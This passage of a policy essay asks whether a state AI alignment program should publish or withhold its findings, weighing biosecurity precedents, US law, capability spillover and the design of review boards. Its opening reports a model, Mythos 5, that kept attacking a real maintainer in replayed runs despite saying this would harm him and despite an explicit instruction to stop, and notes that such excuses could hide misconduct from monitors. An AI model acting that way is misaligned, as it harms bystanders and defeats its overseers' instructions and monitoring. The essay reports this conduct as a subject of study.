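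The institute's account was still somewhat flattering. The institute described this as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover," although its researchers had not anticipated the behavior and its general security monitoring detected it only afterward. But readers could see that from the facts the institute disclosed.

On October 23 UK AISI published a second investigation, which it introduced in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In the full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they asked it directly,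 it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Most of the other models the researchers tested also frequently continued the attack, although when questioned separately about the same situation, they said it would cause harm. The researchers warned that a model's faulty excuses could make its misconduct harder for monitoring systems to catch. The institute published this finding even though it is mildly dual-use, because it points developers to a weakness in monitoring that others might exploit.

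The institute withheld some material. The published excerpts replace the names of people and of the test environment with placeholders. A few researchers at the institute and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones. The institute was also giving access to METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review. This was controlled access on a small scale. METR's part is especially useful because an outsider can check whether the institute left out anything important for the wrong reasons.

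The two reports are good evidence that the institute will publish findings that embarrass it. They also reflected badly on Anthropic, whose cooperation the institute needs to test unreleased models. But the institute could not easily have kept the accident secret, since the maintainer and GitHub knew about it. A harder test would be an embarrassing result that nobody outside the government knew about, because the public might never find out if the institute withheld it.

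### What the institute promises to publish

UK AISI says on its blog that it shares "many" of its tools and findings, but the blog gives no rule for choosing which ones and no way to appeal a decision to withhold. The institute publishes some results about weak safeguards, though these can't show how much it withholds. On October 26, for example, it posted a study of removing risky material from the data used to train biological AI models. The method worked, but further training could undo it.

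The rules for outside researchers are easier to examine. The institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research at universities, nonprofits and some companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) provides the standard contract for projects that the British government funds.

The contract does not require researchers to get approval before publishing their results, and it lets them use the grant to pay for publication. Researchers own what they produce, and the government gets a permanent license to use and publish it in support of other projects. These terms are more generous than those of the US Department of Homeland Security's life-science contracts, which typically let the department object to publication.

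The confidentiality clause is less clear. Researchers may not disclose confidential information "belonging to" the department without written consent, and the definition of confidential information includes anything the parties develop during the project. Researchers should be able to disclose their own results without consent, because they own them. Ownership might be disputed for results that came partly from the institute's staff, who advise on the projects.

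The government can also put pressure on researchers through their funding. Funded researchers must immediately report anything that could damage the reputation of the department or the project. If an employee "otherwise brings the Authority into disrepute," the department can stop paying and demand repayment. The clause looks like standard language aimed at misconduct, but a nervous university might read it as a warning against publishing a paper that embarrasses the institute. The department can also end any grant without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice. It pays monthly in arrears, and UK AISI's *Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that the terms were not negotiable.

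None of this amounts to a veto, because a researcher willing to lose the grant could still publish. Most projects are meant to last only four to six months, so the threat of losing it would soon end, though the researcher might want another grant. The pressure resembles the NSABB's informal influence over scientists who depended on NIH money, and it would work best on unannounced results.

Industry has a more direct role here than it had in the ferret dispute. UK AISI says the Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The British contract applies only to projects DSIT funds, and the department warns that other backers may set different terms. A researcher studying a flaw in a backer's product would therefore need to check who was funding the project and what the funder's contract allowed.

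### Who could stop a report

The American center is part of the Commerce Department, and the British institute where Järviniemi and colleagues work is a research organization within DSIT. Both answer more directly to politicians than a court or an independent regulator would. A cabinet secretary in Washington or a minister in London could presumably hold back a report without having to prove it was dangerous.

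The institute has about eight times the center's budget, which helps it hire researchers and carry out long investigations but would not protect it from an order to stay silent. Companies also have some influence over both bodies because they can refuse to share unreleased models. The terms with Anthropic that Järviniemi and colleagues described covered who could read the transcripts and did not mention any right to block the conclusions.

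The clearest difference is how the two governments have behaved so far. The American center also published its findings until officials reportedly told it to stop, and a future minister may be able to end the British institute's openness just as easily.

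## Whether withholding would work for alignment findings

A government can keep an alignment result secret, but whether that would make anyone safer depends on the kind of result. Some results are techniques that also make AI more useful or powerful. Others reveal weaknesses, such as a way past a chatbot's safeguards, or are evaluations showing that a particular model is dangerous.

### What publication gives attackers and defenders

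Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a way to judge whether publishing a result prevents more misuse than it causes. They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves, learning it from one another, or reading it in someone else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that last possibility out of the decision, because otherwise every author could justify publishing by pointing to a rival who was about to publish. They would instead have researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do.

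They then ask whether attackers could use the knowledge. That depends on whether attackers would read and understand the paper, how much more skill and equipment they would need, and whether they could turn defensive knowledge into a better attack. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. An insight helps highly skilled groups, code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model's weights help people who cannot afford to train their own.

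Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders and add three more: how many people would start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

The details in the ferret papers would have most helped attackers in the Goldilocks zone, but laboratories watching for dangerous strains needed them too. Any vaccine would have taken months to make and distribute. If misuse is the only concern, redaction with controlled access is the better choice, and the board recommended it at first. But the framework deliberately excludes benefits unrelated to security, including international scientific cooperation, and worries about cooperation helped change the board's mind.

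Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, partly because such misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices. This reason applies less to alignment research, since many of its results concern flaws in the models themselves, which developers can sometimes correct.

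| Question | Useful technique | Weakness | Evaluation of a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm with it? | Developers in a hurry | Attackers | People looking for a model to misuse |
| Would they get it anyway? | Often, because rivals work on the same problems | Often, by trial and error | Often, if they can use the model |
| What else would they need? | A model and the means to train it | Sometimes very little | Working details of the dangerous behavior |
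| Who needs the details for defense? | Every developer who might adopt it | Developers of affected models | The developer and independent testers |
| Is there a solution, and can it spread? | The technique is the solution, if developers adopt it | Sometimes, but not to copies people have downloaded | The developer can restrict the model unless its weights are public |

### Techniques that improve the product

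The best-known case of capability spillover is training from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano, who led some of the early work at OpenAI, first wrote about the idea in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he recalled that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. OpenAI's first experiment worked surprisingly well. An early attempt with language models did not look promising enough to expand, but a larger team completed a language-model version in 2019, and colleagues later applied the method to products.

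OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the technique, in late 2022, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. All the leading laboratories now use the technique, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) says the technique is commercially appealing partly because it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult people, which companies want whether or not they worry about catastrophes.

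People disagree about how much research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) sped up AI. Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some on early language models, had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days." In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic estimated that ChatGPT had drawn an extra $10 billion into AI and brought powerful systems 8 to 16 weeks closer, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought them one to four weeks closer.

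Much of the disagreement was about what would have happened without human feedback. Christiano thought that training on good sample conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed the technique anyway. The critic replied that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set it up by then, except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The critic also cited the bad behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently used ordinary training instead. Others suspected that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. These are informed guesses that nobody can test.

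Even if the critic was right, keeping the research papers secret would have prevented only part of the spillover. OpenAI both developed the technique and sold the product, so secrecy would not have stopped it from using the technique. It might have slowed OpenAI's rivals and given the company a longer lead. The ferret researchers, by contrast, did not intend to release their viruses, and the feared misuse would have come from readers. A state alignment program that sells nothing is closer to the ferret laboratories, because its techniques can affect the market only after someone outside the program gets them.

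But withholding a technique also withholds its safety benefit. Christiano argued that researchers need basic solutions before they can study harder problems, and that several more ambitious proposals build on human feedback. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method with a low "safety tax," meaning it requires little extra work and causes little loss of capability. The techniques that companies adopt willingly are therefore often those that improve their products or at least do not harm them. A government that withheld everything with commercial value would hold back the safety methods that companies are most likely to adopt without a legal requirement.

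Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, may be an exception, because it could help designers build stronger models as well as detect dangerous ones. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, an online essay from before the recent surge in AI capabilities, found that such work had produced very few capability gains. It predicted that this would change as the tools improved, because a tool that explains a model well should help with both building and detection. It recommended showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a small trusted group first and publishing the rest widely. Researchers consulted for the essay disagreed. Nate Soares wanted a large community that shared its findings internally and kept them from everyone else. Neel Nanda worried that secrecy would paralyze a young field, and thought that most research harmful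 enough to withhold was probably not worth doing.

An alignment technique can also do harm when it works as intended, since an AI that reliably obeys its operators will obey malicious ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think reducing this risk will take technical measures, such as more robust models, and especially good governance. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, warn that the methods used to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing history or politics. They cite a report that China's internet regulator makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Withholding future papers would do little to prevent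 this, because governments and companies already have the basic methods. Ball and Hackemann call instead for competition between models, better audits and public education, and do not want alignment research to stop.

### Weaknesses and dangerous models

The case for withholding is stronger when a result shows how to defeat a safeguard, because a short delay gives the developer time to repair the safeguard. If nobody knows how to repair it, the delay has no obvious end, and secrecy keeps out researchers who might find a solution. Attackers may also find the same weakness by trial and error on a public chatbot while outside researchers don't know about it.

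Publishing a weakness also carries a risk that the ferret papers did not, because future AI models may learn from the text. *Alignment Pretraining* presents evidence that writing about misaligned AI can make models trained on it more misaligned. *Consider keeping your threat models private* makes a similar argument based on an Anthropic experiment, in which training models on documents about reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) made them reward hack more. This is a reason to keep some papers out of training data, but not necessarily from human readers. Developers could filter the papers out, though a careless developer might not.

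In evaluations of dangerous models, it is usually easier to separate what the public needs from what an attacker wants. Customers and lawmakers can act on the conclusion that a model helps with serious crimes without seeing the answers it gave. An attacker learns which model to try, but anyone with access to the model could find that out by testing it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure that separate openness about evidence from openness about dangerous capabilities. Authors could then explain how they reached a conclusion while restricting material that would help someone misuse the model.

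Withholding too much would further reduce independent checking of alignment findings, which is probably already uncommon. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though this was a small pilot and Navaie did all the scoring. The early mistake about the lethality of Fouchier's virus shows why such checks matter. A secret evaluation could similarly exaggerate a model's danger or miss it, so independent testers need to see the details even if the public does not.

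### Carrying biology's rules over to language models

A government that wanted to screen alignment results might start with its existing rules for biology. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) adapted the NSABB's seven categories of worrying research to AI. In their version, the category for making a pathogen more harmful covers enabling more persuasive disinformation or better cyberattacks. The category for defeating immunity covers evading countermeasures such as fact-checking software and watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify AI-generated text. The category for changing which species a pathogen infects covers lowering the cost of an attack so that more people can carry one out.

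They concluded that research on large language models as a whole meets the criteria. In biology, the label "dual-use research of concern" was meant for a small share of the field, and it helps reviewers choose which papers to read. It can't do that if it covers all language-model research. The rewritten categories also describe harmful uses of AI but not capability spillover. A paper on defeating safeguards would fall under them, but a safety technique that made models much more profitable might not.

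Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledged that the instruction in biology's guidelines to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios is hard to apply in a laboratory, and that strict rules could damage open science and put less established researchers at a disadvantage. They also noted that the main AI developers rely little on government grants, so the threat of losing public money does not constrain them, and that rules in one country may not prevent misuse in another. The funding objection does not apply to a state alignment program, because the government pays for the work, but the objection about other countries does.

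They thought the label would be valuable partly as a political signal that AI matters to society. Their recommendations include better training data, watermarks, clearer responsibility for harm, and testing models for abuse. They want developers to publish the test results alongside each model. So even this attempt to apply biology's rules is mostly an argument for disclosing evaluations, and it offers little help in deciding which papers to withhold.

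### An illustrative calculation

Secrecy can lose its value quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that other groups rediscover a withheld result at a constant rate of 0.2 times a month. The average wait before the first rediscovery is 1 ÷ 0.2, or five months. If the result also leaks at a rate of 0.05 a month, the combined rate is 0.25 and the average wait falls to four months.

During those four months, other developers lack the safety benefit. If five of them would have used the result immediately, together they lose an average of 20 developer-months of safer AI. A longer delay prevents more harm but also adds to this loss. If both grow steadily, a delay is worthwhile, whatever its length, only if a month of misuse or spillover would do more damage than a month without the safety benefit.

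Delay is easier to justify if someone is preparing a fix. At the combined rate of 0.25 per month, the secret has about a 61% chance of lasting two months, but only a 5% chance of lasting a year. The government could also share the result with the five developers in confidence. That would avoid most of the harm from withholding it, but more people could then leak it. If the leak rate rose to 0.3 per month, the secret would last two months on average.

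The example assumes that whoever rediscovers the result publishes it, but a company might keep it secret. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees, reports that leading AI companies already keep some safety research to themselves. Some reasons are harmless, such as a lack of time to write papers. Others are commercial, and the essay cites a news report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If a company rediscovers a government's secret technique and doesn't share it, the company can improve its own products while its rivals still lack the safety benefit.

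### AI that can repeat the research

AI may make rediscovery much faster. In the summer of 2026, two teams using the same OpenAI model submitted proofs of the same quantum cryptography result three hours and 18 minutes apart, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. Researchers from both teams had heard the question at the same institute that month. One of them had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years earlier, and this time had a proof about two weeks after starting. If AI doubled the rediscovery rate in the example to 0.4 a month, the secret would last only a little over two months on average, even if the leak rate stayed the same.

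These teams needed only a good question, and an agency that announces it is withholding a way to make models more honest tells everyone that one probably exists. Alignment results may take longer to rediscover than proofs, though, because researchers often have to train models and interpret messy experiments. Outsiders may also be unable to tell rediscovery from a leak. In September 2026, according to Scientific American, a mathematician alleged that OpenAI had learned of unpublished progress on a famous problem and adopted the same method, which OpenAI denied. A government that suspected a leak could face a similar dispute.

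Repeating the ferret experiments required animals, dangerous viruses and a secure laboratory. Much alignment research requires only computers, and AI agents can increasingly do the programming. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) found that agents' success at redoing machine-learning experiments fell sharply as researchers removed more of the original code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that by April 2026 agents could recover a large share of published social-science results from the papers and data, without the code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents handled all the research engineering in two AI projects, though they wrote poor papers. Withholding only the code would therefore be a weak way to keep others from repeating alignment research.

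Withholding the method still makes a result somewhat harder to reproduce. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent that failed to replicate several results its developers were confident in. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), 11 of 13 astrophysics papers left out something a reader would need to follow a single clear path to the published result. But scientists testing a replication want the same answer as the original, and an attacker or a competing company only needs something that works, so missing details probably protect a result less than these failures suggest.

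Some techniques are hard to copy because they require a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that certain innovations bring larger gains to developers with more of it. The companies that could benefit most from a withheld technique of this kind are also among the most likely to discover it themselves, so there may be few developers who could use it but not find it on their own. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies have few important technical secrets, since models with public weights are not far behind the best closed ones.

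### How few developers may need the result

Controlled access may be more practical for some alignment results than it was for the ferret papers. In 2012, hundreds of scientists and many health agencies had a use for the details. A technique for the most powerful models might initially matter to only a handful of companies, which a government could identify and contact quickly. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the public description of the agreement does not appear to cover solutions, such as alignment techniques.

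Sharing findings only with a small group would leave out many people who could use or improve the work. Developers of models with public weights need safety techniques too, and some are in countries that a government might refuse to trust. University researchers could waste time on a problem the group had already solved, or avoid it because they assumed the companies were working on it. The number of people who need access depends on the result. A fix for one company's chatbot may concern only that company, while a general method for detecting deception could help every developer and the independent researchers who test their models.

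## Who should decide on release from a state alignment program

A government that runs or pays for alignment research could let any of seven kinds of people or organizations decide what to release. The table compares them based on the earlier cases.

| Decider | Expertise | Independence | Legal force | Speed | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Know the result best, but may need help judging misuse | Low, since they usually want to publish | Can hold back only their own work | Nine months for GPT-2, about two years for the protein paper | None over rivals |
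| Funding agency | Good on the science, though NIH noticed the ferret problem late | Low, since it chose the work | Strong before the grant, weaker afterward | Can act before the work starts | Reaches foreign grantees, as in Rotterdam |
| Advisory board | Broad, but the NSABB needed flu specialists | Fair, if its host does not control the agenda | None | About two months for the first ferret advice | Persuasion only |
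| Board with binding power | Similar to an advisory board | Depends on who appoints it | Whatever a law or contract gives it | Untested | Mostly domestic |
| Security agency | Excellent on codebreaking, unproven on alignment | Low, since it can use what it withholds | Strong over cleared staff, weak over outsiders | Unknown, because the 2026 dates are secret | Little over foreign laboratories |
| Journals | Good on correctness, weaker on security | Mostly independent of government | Can refuse to print | Held the ferret papers for months | Authors can publish elsewhere |
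| International body | Can gather experts from many countries | Depends on whom it invites | None in WHO's case | Two days for the Geneva meeting | Wide, but advisory |

The people who know a result best usually have a stake in it, and the organizations with the most legal power can use it mainly over people they pay or employ. A sensible system would therefore involve several of these people and organizations in the decision.

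### Researchers and journals

Researchers can hold back a result before anyone else knows it exists, without needing a law. The protein team used this advantage well, getting a fix to the DNA companies long before publishing. The Congressional Research Service describes an older success, in which biologists voluntarily stopped some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s. The statement they agreed on at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, became the starting point for NIH's rules.

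The obvious counterexample is Fouchier's talk in Malta, which he gave before any security review of his paper. Authors who expect scrutiny may also learn to stress the benefits of their work. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount that the scientists who reconstructed the 1918 flu virus added a statement about protecting public health late in the revision of their paper.

Even careful researchers cannot stop others from repeating their work, as OpenAI found when two students rebuilt GPT-2. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) praised OpenAI for studying misuse during its staged release, but noted that this was voluntary and that not every organization could afford it. In a state program, researchers should have a duty to report problems, because nobody else will notice them as early. But they should not be the only judges of results on which their careers depend.

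Journal editors have less at stake in any one result. Many have voluntarily screened manuscripts for weapons potential since 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Science* handled the protein paper well, rejecting a version that was too vague to reproduce and later accepting controlled access. But an editor can only refuse to publish a paper. A foreign journal could legally publish a paper that an American journal rejected, and an author can now post a preprint without asking anyone.

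Much AI research appears at conferences, whose organizers may be less prepared than journal editors to decide on release. Leins and colleagues examined a paper from a 2019 conference on language technology that used Chinese court records to predict prison terms. The organizers' instructions covered matters such as anonymity and duplicate submissions, but reviewers had no way to reject a paper as unethical until the next year's instructions added one. Leins and colleagues still doubted that the professional society involved had the resources to be an ethical gatekeeper, or that it should try.

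### The funding agency and the security agency

A funder learns about a project first and has the most leverage before it pays. The US government has relied on these advantages since 2012, and the health department's special review led researchers to change three risky projects before they received money. The ferret studies are the main evidence against leaving the decision to the funder, because NIH noticed the problem late and then chose most of what the board heard.

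The funder's conflict of interest can favor either publishing or withholding a paper. An agency that wants to show it spent public money well has a reason to publish impressive results, even risky ones, and to withhold results that make it look careless or show that an expensive project failed. These incentives don't prove bad faith, and agencies sometimes act against them. NIH supported redaction at first, and Britain's AI Security Institute published a detailed account of its own accident. But outsiders can criticize a paper that a funder releases too readily, while they may never learn about one that it withholds.

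A security agency may know what foreign laboratories have already discovered and what they are trying to steal. The codebreaking case of 2026 supports giving such an agency a role in the decision, since the NSA could check the results itself. But the NSA's earlier secret attempt to weaken encryption is a reason not to let a security agency decide alone. An agency that spies on foreign AI systems might likewise want to keep a weakness in them secret.

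Security officials also have an incentive to prefer secrecy, because they may get the blame if someone misuses a paper they approved, while few people will notice the benefits lost when they withhold one. This bias is sometimes useful, because a government can release a withheld paper later but cannot take back a published one. It is less useful for judging whether a training method makes models more honest, since a security agency may have no special knowledge of that question.

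The funder and the security agency will often disagree about release, which helps whoever has to decide. They are most likely to agree to withhold results when an evaluation shows that a government's own AI system is unsafe. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that secrecy was right, because the funder might be embarrassed and the security agency might fear that an enemy would exploit the flaw. Someone outside both should decide whether to release those results.

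### Advisory boards and boards with binding power

An advisory board can bring in outsiders without giving them power to censor anyone. In December 2011, *Science* and *Nature* were free to ignore the board's advice on the ferret papers, but they continued to hold the papers while they considered it. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 at a meeting that NIH arranged, which showed how much such a board depends on its host. The Congressional Research Service noted that the board listed the factors it had considered without stating their relative importance, which makes its reasoning hard to apply to another paper.

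A minister would find it harder to quietly overrule a board with binding power, and the public would know whom to hold responsible. In this history, no independent board had binding power over a finished paper. The closest example is the Dutch export license, which Fouchier applied for under protest because he could otherwise have faced prosecution. But civil servants and politicians decided whether to grant it, and the dispute left the meaning of "basic scientific research" unsettled. A binding board with an equally vague rule would have the same problem.

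A close vote also matters more when the board's decision is binding. The 2012 vote on Fouchier's paper was 12 to 6, and much of the evidence was uncertain. A reasonable compromise would let a board delay a state program's own papers for a limited time and require an elected official to take public responsibility for any longer delay.

### An international body

Secrecy in one country achieves little if a laboratory in another publishes the same result. An international body could help governments agree on what to withhold and make sure foreign developers get what they need. WHO's 2012 Geneva meeting is the best example, since it gave experts from several countries controlled access to the ferret papers. But most of the experts were flu researchers, and the US government was free to ignore their advice.

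In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Such a channel could carry a warning about a dangerous flaw, but agreeing to it is a much smaller concession than letting a third party decide what their scientists publish.

### What American law allows the government to stop

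A prior restraint is a government order that stops someone from publishing, rather than a penalty imposed afterward. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court recognized a very narrow exception for national security, under which the government could, for example, block publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam.

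The case most like a dispute over a scientific paper came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article about how the hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. The author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer who had never held a security clearance. Officials said that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

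In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical material in a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. Judge Robert Warren did not think the article would let someone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that courts could later correct a mistaken restraint on the press, while mistakenly allowing publication might help cause a nuclear war. He called this a "disparity of risk."

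Warren gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. Those documents were historical, the government had shown little harm from them beyond embarrassment, and no specific law applied to them as the Atomic Energy Act did in his case. He called the law the "most vital difference," but concluded that he could have issued the injunction without it.

Before ruling, Warren offered to appoint five mediators with security clearances: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge to lead them. They would have had ten days to report on their progress. He said he would issue the injunction if either side refused, and he did. The Federation of American Scientists, which had urged an out-of-court settlement, warned that genetic engineering might one day raise the same conflict.

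The injunction lasted about six months. The government dropped the case after other newspapers published the secret information, and the magazine printed the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The United States Court of Appeals, Seventh Circuit, dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), so no higher court decided whether Warren was right. The lawsuit also damaged the secret it was meant to protect. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that officials had in effect confirmed that Morland's account was substantially correct.

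The US government would probably find it harder to stop an outsider from publishing an alignment result. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment someone produces them, but no law does this for AI research. The government would also have to show something like grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A reliable way to make widely available models help with mass killing might meet that standard, but a method that makes commercial models more capable almost certainly would not.

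The government has much more power over people who work for it. It can classify what its staff and contractors produce and make them promise to submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his earnings from a book he published without the review he had agreed to, even though the government did not argue that the book contained classified information.

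A state program can control its employees' papers fairly well and its grantees' papers to some extent, but it has almost no power over an outsider who finds the same result independently. University researchers with grants can agree to give notice before publishing or to accept a delay, though a court may reject broader terms. In 1991 a federal district court struck down a contract clause that let NIH stop Stanford researchers from publishing preliminary results about an artificial heart device.

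### China's draft export controls

Governments elsewhere may have more room to use licensing. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne, one of the commerce ministry's aims was to prevent misuse, such as AI systems writing and modifying malicious software by themselves. The public could comment until November 15, but companies had to start registering certain transfers abroad on the day the draft came out.

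The draft also covers technologies in other fields. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China would ban exports of 14 of the 40 added technologies and restrict the other 26. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defense or core government work. A Chinese state alignment program might well study such systems.

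China's draft export controls would not cover technology already public through academic papers or open-source releases, or foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft leaves open whether publishing a new result is itself an export, which is the question that caused the Dutch dispute. If it is, officials could review a paper before release, but otherwise a scientist could avoid the controls by publishing. Leins and colleagues wrote in 2020 that export controls did not govern algorithms, but China's draft shows that this is changing quickly.

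### Rules that would have helped

Nobody can predict every dangerous result at the grant stage, as the Australian mousepox experiment showed. But the program and the researchers can agree in advance on whom to notify, how long a delay may last and who may see the details. Researchers would know the terms before accepting the money, and officials would have less room to invent new ones after seeing an embarrassing result.

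Reviews also need deadlines. The board's members felt rushed in 2011, while the gain-of-function projects suspended in 2025 waited more than a year for a new policy. The US executive order of June 2026 asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) explains that this review is voluntary and gives officials no authority to block a model. A deadline for papers would work better if authors were automatically free to publish once it passed.

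Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order created much of what a workable system needs but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relies on broad executive discretion and tries to avoid the usual accountability. By October the administration still had not published the resulting framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with other governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the framework a "de facto" licensing system, and a voluntary review can become hard to refuse even if nobody has written down its limits.

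A state program should publish its rules and the reasons for each decision to withhold, leaving out only what would help someone misuse the result. In 2012 the NSABB published the reasons of both its majority and its dissenters, so outsiders can still judge its decision. A program should also disclose its reviewers' names, as the 2026 biology policy requires.

Some reviewers need clearances so that they can see the intelligence behind a security agency's warning. Keim and his colleagues had to take the warning they received "on faith." But clearances come with restrictions. The editors of *The Progressive* refused them because the required agreements would have limited what they could publish, so they could not attend the closed hearings in their own case. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell the editors what they had heard. Clearing a few board members would be better than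 requiring clearances from every author.

Authors should be able to appeal to people who did not make the first decision, as the 1981 cryptography plan allowed. The appeal should cover delays as well as refusals, because a researcher can lose credit for a discovery during a long delay. The Dutch appeal court refused to rule on Fouchier's complaint because he had eventually received his license, so ordinary courts may not provide this protection.

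Secrecy should end on a fixed date unless the board votes to renew it. American classification rules from 2009 usually set a limit of ten years when an official cannot name an earlier date. That is far too long for most AI results, which can become outdated within months. Six months would be a better default, or less if developers can fix the problem sooner.

The program should also set up a way to provide controlled access before it needs one, which the US government had not done in 2012. It could keep a current list of developers and independent testers, sign confidentiality agreements with them in advance, and practice once a year by sharing a harmless result with them.

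### An invented result, from grant to release

Suppose a university team receives a government grant to make AI models more honest about their own work. The contract lets the team publish by default, but the program can delay a paper for ten days while its staff look for problems. If they find one, an independent board can extend the delay to 45 days in total. The board must publish its reasons if it withholds details for longer. Everyone knows these terms before the research starts. The US government had no comparable system when it funded the ferret studies.

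After 14 months the team finds a training method that halves the number of false claims a model makes about what it has done. The method also lets the model solve 15% more programming problems. The team was not aiming for this gain, so the grant review could not have caught it. The contract requires the researchers to report the gain before they describe the method at a conference. In 2011 Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta before the board had seen his paper.

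The team finishes its paper, and the program's staff send it to the board because the method might also advance AI capabilities. The board shares the full method with five developers and two independent laboratories that have already signed agreements. They test it on larger models while the board considers the paper. In 2011 the process would have stalled at this point, because officials had no organization or legal arrangement for sharing the details.

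The developers report that the honesty gain holds up, while the programming gain falls to 5% on larger models. The board hears from the authors and from two skeptics with no connection to the project. A security agency argues that a foreign laboratory would benefit from the method. Two board members with clearances read the underlying intelligence and find that it covers the laboratory's general progress but contains little about this kind of training.

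On day 42 the board votes five to two to publish the paper and its code. The majority thinks every developer should have the honesty improvement, and that further delay would mostly extend the lead of the five developers that already have it. The dissenters think even a small programming gain could help companies build dangerous models sooner. The board publishes both arguments with the paper.

The decision would be harder if the programming gain had been 50%. The board could keep the details within the group for six months while developers prepared better tests for the stronger models they expected to build. But no fix would remove the spillover, so this delay would differ from waiting for DNA companies to update their software. The disagreement over how much human-feedback training sped up AI suggests that informed board members could reach very different estimates. A good procedure would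 require them to explain those estimates, but they would still have to judge how much extra capability to accept for a given gain in honesty.

### The case against any standing review

Most alignment papers are probably not dangerous enough to need special review, and a permanent review system could delay all of them and make researchers more cautious. Some universities might turn down the program's funding, and the Congressional Research Service warned that scientists might avoid a system that seemed secretive or arbitrary. The program could then lose good researchers while catching very few dangerous papers.

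A required security review would also remove American research's exemption from export controls. If the subject is on the control list, a rule meant to delay a few papers could then bar foreign students from working on it unless their university got a license.

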